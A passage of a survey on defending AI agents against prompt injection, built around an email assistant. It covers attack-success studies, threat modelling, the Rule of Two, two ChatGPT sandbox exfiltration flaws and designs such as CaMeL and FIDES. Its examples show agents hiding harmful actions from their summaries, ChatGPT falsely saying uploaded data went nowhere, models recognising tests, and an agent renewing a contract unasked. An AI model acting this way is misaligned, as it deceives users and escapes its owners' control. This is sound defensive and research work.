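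Other results show that adaptive attacks have limits. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted two automated methods to AgentDojo. The better one, which needed no access to the model's internals, succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. The other method, which was gradient-based, succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to the instability of its search under a reasonable computing budget. Gradients can make a search for attacks more efficient in principle, but a tester who has the weights shouldn't assume that a gradient-based attack is the strongest available.

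Whether an attack works on other models seems to depend on which model it first beat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A public collection of old attacks may therefore be a weak test of a strong new model.

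The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as upper bounds for attacks of this kind, because contestants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. However, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Even against Opus, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

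### Faults a tester can't reach or recognise

The same contest shows how a tester can trigger a fault and not notice it. In nearly every scenario, the attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the message exists.

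This kind of concealment was common. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those, its answer met the contest's criteria for hiding the action. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action far less often, and its answer met the criteria in about a quarter of those cases. A language model judged the answers, so these shares are approximate. Most agents keep a history of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these histories are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

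Other faults lie in code that the tester's messages never run. Suppose the email assistant has a nightly job that indexes new attachments and copies them into a folder that every employee can search. A tester could send messages for weeks without running the faulty code. A downloaded model might also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and testers have practically no chance of typing the trigger by accident.

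### The dispute over black-box audits

In the paper that set out the four levels of access, Casper and colleagues also criticize audits that rely on inputs and outputs alone. Three of their criticisms bear directly on applications. First, there are too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different 20-token messages, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and they tend to miss failures unlike those they had in mind. Second, auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, so they can't tell, for example, what a filter contributes. Third, the results depend on which questions the auditor asks, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

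Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, responded in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. To the first criticism, she replies that she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated actual people, instead of making up inputs. She accepts that a black-box audit can't examine components separately but doesn't consider this a flaw, because an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is the job of whoever fixes it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. On the third criticism, she says a system's reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes the tests, and that auditors should use several tests instead of one.

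O'Neil's first reply is convincing for the systems she has in mind. Past decisions are the best evidence of whether a hospital's algorithm treats Black patients worse than others, and the patients weren't trying to make the algorithm fail. Records of the email assistant's real use would show how often it sends a summary to the wrong colleague, but they would be much weaker evidence about attacks. A new product has no records, and last year's mail contains only the attacks that people tried last year. O'Neil also gets her data from the companies, or from regulators who insist on it. A tester with only a chat window doesn't have that data, so the kind of audit she defends already requires more access than chat testing does.

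If a tester makes the assistant send out a confidential file, the assistant has failed, and the auditor needn't know which component was at fault. But if the attacks fail, the auditor does need to know which component stopped them. In AutoDojo's tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every filter placed in front of that model looked nearly perfect. Someone who took this as evidence that a filter works and then switched to a cheaper model could be badly exposed. A check in the mail tool's code that rejects outside addresses would keep working after the switch.

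A battery of tests reduces the influence of any one set of questions, as O'Neil says, but it offers less protection against a developer who has seen the whole battery and tuned the product to pass it. Models may also behave differently under test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use. The institute later reported, in October 2026, that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. O'Neil's standard of consistently passing is sensible when the thing under test doesn't react to the test, but an attacker or a developer with a product to sell may react to it.

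On balance, Casper and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is that no attacker can cause a particular effect. But they stress access to the model's internals more than an application's owner needs to. An auditor could find the nightly job that copies attachments in the source code and configuration, but not in the model's weights.

### What red-teaming does well

A successful attack shows that a fault is real. A reviewer who suspects from the code that a filter runs too late may have to persuade developers that the flaw is exploitable. A recording of the assistant sending a test file to an outside address is much harder to dispute, and developers can replay the attack after the repair to check that it no longer works.

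Red-teaming can also expose interactions that nobody predicted. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a hidden one, and compares the two runs. It relies on attackers not knowing the hidden request. Nasr and colleagues' search used no information about the defence, but it still succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. By chance, it had found messages that took effect only in the run with the real request, so the comparison did not detect them. When the attacker knew how the defence worked, the success rate rose to 95%. A reviewer might have predicted from the design that an informed attack would succeed, but probably not that an uninformed one would.

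Outsiders can red-team a product without its developer's cooperation, so a customer who can't get a vendor's source code can still test the product. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe how researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers notified OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product to make the attack less likely to work only after they published.

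In a study presented at a 2024 conference on AI ethics, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including ones on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. In all six exercises, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The exercises had little else in common. Some organisations hired experts, some used crowdworkers or visitors to a conference, and some had language models do the testing. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which left harder areas untested. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of what testers found, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues could see only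 what companies disclosed, and practice may have improved since, but they found no accepted standard for what an exercise should cover or report.

The surveyed research also paid more attention to harmful text than to the failures that matter most in an application. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 33 dealt with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private information or producing insecure code.

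Feffer and colleagues recommend that a report on red-teaming state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developers did about the findings, and which other evaluations they carried out. It should also name any significant risks that the testers knowingly did not examine. For the email assistant, a useful report would state how many attempts the testers made, whether they knew how the filter worked and could adapt to it, and whether they checked the tool calls or only read the answers. It should also disclose if nobody sent the assistant a message from an outside account.

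## Reviewing the architecture: data flows, permissions and ways out

In an architecture review, the reviewer works from the application's design, traces where data enters, what it can influence and where it can leave, and considers what an attacker could do at each step. Security engineers call this threat modelling. For example, a reviewer who lists every program that handles the email assistant's incoming mail would find, without sending any messages, the nightly job that copies attachments into a shared folder. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the procedure for software in general, and its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adapts it to AI applications.

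### From documents to a diagram

Reviewers first write down what the application is for, who uses it and what needs protecting. For the email assistant, the things to protect include the employee's mail, her reputation with the people she writes to and the company's documents. In its AI guidance, Microsoft adds less tangible assets that it thinks teams often under-protect, such as correct answers and users' trust. It also advises teams to decide what the system should never do. The claim that no outside message can make the assistant send out a company document is one such rule, and reviewers can check the rest of the design against it.

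The reviewer then collects diagrams, configuration files, permission lists and network rules. The diagrams show how the developers think the parts connect, and the configuration files show which tools and data sources are switched on. Permission lists show what each credential allows, which can be more than the application needs. For example, the assistant might read only one employee's mail but use a credential that opens every mailbox in the company. Network rules show which outside addresses each machine can contact. Microsoft stresses that the review must describe the system as it really operates, so the reviewer has to check the diagrams against the other records. If a vendor supplies some parts, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking for the vendor's own threat models and past security audits.

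The reviewer uses this material to draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the main parts of the system and uses arrows to show how data moves between them. Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it, and including only the detail that the security questions need. For the email assistant, the parts are the employee's browser, the orchestrator, the mailbox, the document store, the model, the mail tool, the output filter and the logs. If the company rents its model, the arrow from the orchestrator to the model shows data leaving the company, because every prompt goes to the provider along with the retrieved mail. The nightly job gets its own box and an arrow from the mailbox to the shared folder, even though no employee's request starts it.

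Next, the reviewer marks the trust boundaries, usually as dashed red lines across the arrows. These include the boundaries already described at the prompt, the mail tool and the browser. Microsoft also treats the code that assembles the prompt as a boundary, because developers make many unstated assumptions there about which text they can trust. Microsoft reports that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries.

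To mark the boundaries, the reviewer has to decide which parts to trust. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the parts that would undermine the whole system if compromised: the model's weights and system prompt, the code that runs and confines the tools, the credential store, and the pipeline that indexes the company's own documents. User input, outside content and tool output do not belong on the list, nor does the text the model writes, which the survey compares to code from an untrusted programmer. By this standard, the nightly job is a serious finding because it puts strangers' attachments into an index that the rest of the system trusts.

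### Listing the threats at each crossing

The usual checklist for finding threats is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for conventional software. It is named for the initials of six kinds of threat, and the reviewer checks whether each kind could occur in each part of the diagram.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An outsider's message appears to come from a colleague |
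| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Text in the supplier's mail alters the summary the manager receives |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | The log shows only that the employee sent a message, so nobody can tell whether she or the supplier's text caused it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to someone with no right to it | A confidential file leaves as an attachment |
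| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of huge attachments stops the search from working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An outsider causes an action that uses the employee's rights |

Prompt injection has no row of its own, although it could cause at least three of these examples. *ASTRIDE* (2025) therefore adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. OpenAI recommends established frameworks, including STRIDE, and thinks the main change when applying them is that organisations should treat the agent as an actor inside the company as well as a service. The extra category may help a reviewer who is new to language models, but a reviewer who remembers that any text in the prompt can influence any later action will find the important threats with either method.

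*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) also starts from STRIDE but turns its categories into yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary. Where text enters the prompt, the reviewer asks, "Is this text safe to place in trusted instructions?" At later boundaries, the reviewer asks whether a value is safe to pass to the code that will execute it, and whether an action stays within its permitted files and limits. For the supplier's mail, the answer to the first question is always no, since nobody can vouch for what a stranger writes, so the assistant's safety depends on the later checks.

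A checklist helps novices avoid overlooking whole categories of threat, but Microsoft warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would catch. To find these, Microsoft recommends writing down the design's security assumptions and considering what would happen if each were false. For the email assistant, one assumption is that mail from a colleague contains only the colleague's own words, which is false when the colleague forwards a supplier's message. Microsoft suggests a meeting of at least two hours with developers, testers, product owners and security staff, who spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

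The group also has to rank the threats it finds. The traditional method multiplies each threat's harm by its likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for systems at very large scale, where even very rare failures happen every day. It ranks threats by harm alone and uses likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. This argument is weaker for an assistant with a few hundred users, but likelihood is a poor guide there too, because attackers can reuse a message that works.

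The review produces the diagram and a list of threats, each with an owner and a planned response. A good threat description includes the attacker, the conditions they need, what they do and the consequences. For example, an entry might read, "A supplier who knows an employee's address sends a message that the assistant later retrieves. The text makes the assistant attach a contract to a reply, and the supplier obtains another customer's prices." Developers can turn such an entry directly into a test of the safeguard. OpenAI adds that the record should state what will trigger a new review. For the email assistant, a new tool or data source would be an obvious trigger.

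### What gets in and what can get out

A table of data sources makes the reviewer's findings about the email assistant easier to check. This table assumes the developers have not restricted the tools beyond the employee's own permissions.

| Data source | Who can write to it | What the model can do after reading it | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | The employee, and the author of any text she pastes in | Search her mail and documents, and send mail as her | Mail to a wrong recipient |
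| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who has her address | The same, if it follows instructions in the text | Mail to an outsider, or an address that the browser contacts to load a picture |
| Company documents | Any colleague with editing rights | The same, and repeat false information from the document | The same routes, plus the prompt sent to the model's provider |
| Shared folder filled by the nightly job | Any outsider who sends an attachment | The same, in any employee's session | Colleagues opening the folder, with no model involved |
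| Results returned by tools | The service behind each tool, and anyone whose data it returns | Choose its next tool call | Search terms or other values sent to an outside service |
| Saved conversations | Anyone whose text entered an earlier conversation | Act on old text during a new request | Logs that too many people can read |

The third column hardly varies, because all these texts end up in the same prompt and the model has the same tools whichever text it is reading. A supplier's message can therefore lead to the same actions as the employee's own request.

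OpenAI offers three terms for comparing such designs. The reachable surface is everything an agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Requiring the email assistant to ask the employee before it sends anything reduces the maximum completed effect, but the assistant can still read confidential mail, and data could still leave through a picture in the displayed answer. OpenAI similarly notes that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approving the final message doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or close other permitted routes.

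An agent can also stay within its permissions and do something nobody asked it to do. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so every component allows the payment, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. A reviewer who checked each permission separately would miss this problem.

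### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who want a quicker test than a full review can check for the three capabilities that Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it to them. The email assistant has all three, and Willison cites a tool that reads email as a perfect source of untrusted content.

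Willison lists 17 cases of such theft from April 2023 to June 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. This suggests that routes out are the most practical of the three to control. However, Willison calls the possible routes almost limitless, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer a link may be one. People who connect tools from different suppliers can also create the combination themselves, even if no supplier has made a mistake.

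The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. A planted message that makes the email assistant delete a contract or send an insulting reply could do serious harm without stealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions by widening the third property. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

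- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state (for example, delete a file) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like this one and finds three ways to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to anything sensitive, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The third option would suit the employee who wants a summary sent to her manager, because the manager could be a trusted recipient.

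Willison generally liked the rule but described a gap in it in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as safe, but Willison points out that this combination can cause harm even when the agent has no access to anything private. For example, a stranger could deface a public web page through an agent that reads public comments and edits the page.

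Because the rule covers only a single session, it leaves another gap. If an outsider's text gets into the shared folder in one session, the assistant may retrieve it in another session in which it trusts all company documents. The second session would appear to comply with the rule only because the reviewer had misclassified the folder. Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule doesn't address agents' ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. A safeguard that relies on a busy employee reading every draft depends on chance, so it can't provide the deterministic reduction in risk that Meta claims.

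### Designing for a model that attackers can still fool

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so designers should assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve. He compares the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary code that don't depend on a model's judgement.

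The reviewer can estimate the damage by imagining the supplier operating the mail tool from the employee's account, because the worst result of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model reading the supplier's message should not be able to search the employee's mailbox, because the supplier has no right to do so.

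Applying the rule strictly would make the assistant much less useful. For instance, it could not compare the supplier's explanation with the company's internal records in a single step. Developers can recover some of that usefulness with designs that separate reading untrusted text from choosing actions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that extra controls make a system more complex, slower and more costly to run.

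Because the newest models resist most attacks, designing as if they had no resistance may waste effort where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as labelling the wrong message. The case for designing this way is much stronger when an assistant can send out confidential files, because it can't retrieve them and contestants sometimes beat even the most resistant model that Dziemian and colleagues tested. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for a language model. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, since attackers probably need several attempts to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal them.

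### Two failures of isolation in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can run Python code, for example to analyse an uploaded spreadsheet. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct access to the internet. In 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed two flaws in this isolation. OpenAI has since fixed both.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes the first. The container blocked ordinary internet connections but could still look up domain names to find the numerical addresses of websites. These lookups pass through other servers on the internet and can carry hidden data, a weakness known as DNS tunnelling. In one demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acting as a doctor secretly sent out a patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had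 gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

ChatGPT normally shows users what it is about to send to an outside service and asks for approval. In this case it did neither, because the model treated the container as unable to send data out. The designers had blocked the usual ways out. To find any that remained, a reviewer would have had to list every service the container could reach, including background services such as name lookup that users never see, and check whether a request to each one could carry data.

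Check Point disclosed the second flaw in September, under the title *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. Containers sometimes need to install software packages. As TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains, OpenAI supplied these through an internal package server so that containers wouldn't need internet access. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other directly, but they could all reach this server, where any container could attach notes to an item and any other could read them.

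To use this route, an attacker first had to get a malicious instruction into the victim's session, for instance through a shared conversation. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question as usual. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded only after reading the data. The article also cites Check Point as saying that a later compromise of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, originated in the same shared service. OpenAI has taken the affected server out of use.

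This time, the mistake was to assume that containers with no direct connection could not exchange data. A data-flow diagram could easily have contained the same mistake by showing only the packages going from the server to each container. The reviewer would have had to check the server's permissions to learn that containers could also write to it, and then check whether one account could read what another had written. Moia and colleagues include shared infrastructure among the design choices that affect a system's security, and here the containers were connected through a service meant to protect them.

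Outside researchers found both flaws by experimenting with the running product. Check Point established the second by writing data from one account's container and reading it from another's. The cases show that a reviewer should confirm important assumptions by experiment. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the cause of the first flaw internally, and it finished the repair on 20 February, more than a month before publication. Neither case shows whether OpenAI had reviewed these parts of the design and missed the problem.

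### How many faults a review catches

A review can be only as accurate as its picture of the system, which may go out of date soon after the review if someone connects a new tool or gives a credential wider permissions to get past an error. *ASTRIDE* uses AI models to read architecture diagrams and list the threats, which may save time, but it will probably miss any path the diagram leaves out. Reviewers also have to think of an attack before they can list it, and Microsoft calls thinking like an attacker the most difficult part of the work.

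Recall, the share of all real threats that reviewers identify, measures how well a review finds faults. Precision, the share of identified threats that are real, is easier to measure because it doesn't require a complete list of real threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reports that Scandariato and colleagues measured both for STRIDE, but with students in an academic setting.

Reviewers can apply STRIDE to each part of a diagram or to each interaction between parts. A controlled experiment found a significant difference in recall between these two versions. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared only precision and productivity. It found no significant difference in either, but could not show that the versions were equivalent. The replication does not show how many threats each version misses, which matters most to someone relying on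 a clean review.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) followed professionals in the automotive industry. A team using STRIDE listed 27 threats, and a team using eSTRIDE, a variant meant to produce shorter lists, listed 13. The researchers judged none of the threats to be wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's were too vague to assess because they lacked an attack scenario or a specific weakness. That left the STRIDE team with 12 confirmed threats, four of them high-priority, while the eSTRIDE team had 13, eight of them high-priority. With only one team per method, the difference may reflect the people more than the technique. Still, the result suggests that the length of a threat list is a poor measure of a review's quality. Both teams had perfect precision, but precision doesn't measure how many threats they overlooked.

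There is even less research on how to check whether the threats on a list are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on whether diagrams and language models help people make that judgement, and reports that none of the earlier experiments had examined how to support it. It also reports that practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure. They may well be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than a count of the faults that reviews found and missed.

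## Designs that limit what injected text can cause

Suppose an architecture review shows that a supplier's message can influence the email assistant's mail tool. The company could rebuild the assistant so that the supplier's text cannot determine who receives an email. A reviewer could confirm this property by reading the code, and it would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the model's output. The company could also test whether the model follows planted instructions, but a clean result would provide little evidence about how the model would respond to the next attacker.

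Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six such designs. They start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This applies to tools that could damage or leak data, and to the model's answer, which might contain a link that carries data out or text that misleads another model later. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each design gives up some tasks.

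### Six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request, picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Text planted in the order data can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. The user's own words can still lead to the wrong choice, so every action on the list has to be safe for that user. Developers must also foresee every action. An email assistant built this way couldn't summarise a message, because the model couldn't read it.

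A plan-then-execute agent can do more. The model writes the full list of tool calls before any untrusted data arrives, and the application carries out only those calls. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The model plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address. If an outsider has planted instructions in a calendar entry, the model reads them only after it has made the plan, so they can't add a step or change the recipient. But the model has to read the calendar to write the email, so the planted text can change the body in any way, for example by making the model leave out a meeting, invent one or ask John Doe to approve a payment.

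A fixed plan can also contain steps that an attacker can misuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still be tricked into moving sensitive ones to a public network drive. The pattern doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "deal with whatever the supplier needs".

The map-reduce pattern processes each document in a separate model call that has no access to tools. Each call returns an answer too short to hold an instruction, such as yes or no, and ordinary code or another model combines the answers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the model into labelling it an invoice, as a forged invoice could, but the file can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This holds only if the model that writes the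 email doesn't read the files' text, or file names that an outsider chose. The pattern works poorly for questions that require comparing documents, and someone has to decide in advance which short answers will be useful.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023 and revisits it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its output goes into a named variable, and ordinary software inserts the value into tool calls. The privileged model can therefore tell the application to send a summary to the manager without reading the summary itself. Planted text can't reach the model that controls the tools, but it can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model hide confidential data in it. Beurer-Kellner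 and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because it shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted mail anyway.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program that can call tools and quarantined models. If an employee asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators about her holiday, the program can identify them and send as many messages as needed. As with a plan, outside text can't add steps, but it can alter the values the program handles. The model also has to write code for every case before it has seen any data, which makes exploratory tasks difficult.

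Context minimisation protects against injections in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application deletes the customer's words before the model writes the reply. The planted text can then affect the reply only through the query. But the reply also can't use any details that the query left out.

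Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since none of them is likely to cover every threat.

### CaMeL and the problem of untrusted values

Willison's article describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in his dual-model pattern. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. Someone who can edit the notes may be able to make that model return a different address. If so, the application follows the plan exactly and sends the document to a stranger.

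*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the program sets the subject and body of a message but takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email. Text planted in that email could redirect the message but not change its content, which is the opposite of John Doe's case. A reviewer therefore has to trace where each argument of a tool call comes from.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that outside text can't change a plan's steps, their order or the conditions for running them. Data-flow security means that it can't manipulate the values those steps and conditions use. Plans and dual models provide control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

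Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to provide both. Its privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). If the program computes an address from an email, the address inherits the email's untrusted label.

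Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written in ordinary code. A policy for the mail tool might allow a message only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise require the user's approval. Bob's address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter would ask the user before sending the message.

The design can also improve privacy, because the privileged model sees only the user's request. A company could rent that model from a provider and use a smaller model on its own machines to read the mail.

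### How labels combine

CaMeL applies information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory for agents and presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each value an integrity label, which marks whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

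When an agent combines values x and y, the result is trusted only if both are trusted. Its permitted readers are those who may read both x and y, or readers(x) ∩ readers(y). Suppose the employee, her manager and a lawyer may read a contract, and the employee, her manager and a supplier may read an email. A text that draws on both may go only to the employee and her manager.

Costa and colleagues describe two checks that the system can make before a tool call. The integrity check allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments derive from trusted data. The confidentiality check allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The confidentiality check can't stop prompt injection by itself, since planted text could still make the assistant send an insulting message to a permitted recipient.

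Whether FIDES would allow the employee's original request, to summarise a supplier's mail and send the summary to her manager, depends on the exact rules. The summary derives from untrusted mail, so the full integrity check would block the message. FIDES also supports a looser rule that requires trust in the recipient and the decision to send, but not in the text. Under that rule, the confidentiality check might still block the message because the manager did not receive the supplier's original mail. Developers could omit the confidentiality check when a trusted request names the recipient. Costa and colleagues consider this defensible, since the user presumably intended the disclosure.

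Labels are hard to track through a language model because anything in the prompt can affect anything in the output. The safe approach is to label the output with the combined labels of everything the model read. But then an ordinary agent can't take any more consequential actions after it reads one message from a supplier. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values in variables, so that the planning model sees only the variables' names. It hides a value only if showing it would change the conversation's label, so the planning model keeps as much information as possible.

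Sometimes the planner needs to know what a message says. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model can read the emails and return only yes or no. Costa and colleagues consider such a restricted answer unlikely to carry an attack. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool. An attacker could still create a false meeting but could not make the agent do something unrelated.

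### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the attacks described earlier, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 attack cases in the set that *SecureClaw* (2026) used. It also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, so researchers can measure both how secure a defence is and how much useful work it prevents.

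According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a basic agent on GPT-4o, with and without policy checks. The task figures below are averages over the four environments, and the injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had misclassified.

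| Agent | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents. With checks on both, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent because it hid values in variables, but it completed far fewer than the basic agent did without checks. Its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger planning model.

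The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A company that wants an assistant to do this can't also promise that the assistant will never follow instructions in a file.

The zeros depend on knowing where the attacks would appear. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will plant text. Their result is still good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right.

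### What later tests found

*SecureClaw*, which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo in 2026. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 77% in the original evaluation. Differences in models or set-up may explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because the model must write code to handle the output before seeing it. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out, so the original CaMeL evaluation had to add it.

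Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, their automated adaptive attacker, to test CaMeL and other defences that restrict an agent's actions. In Progent, a model derives a policy from the user's task and can update it during the run, while fixed rules enforce the policy. In DRIFT, a model plans the expected sequence of actions, and a model also judges during the run whether the agent is following the plan. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, then the success rate of the adaptive attack.

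| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 49.1% / 6.4% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 50.9% / 1.0% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 66.7% / 9.0% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
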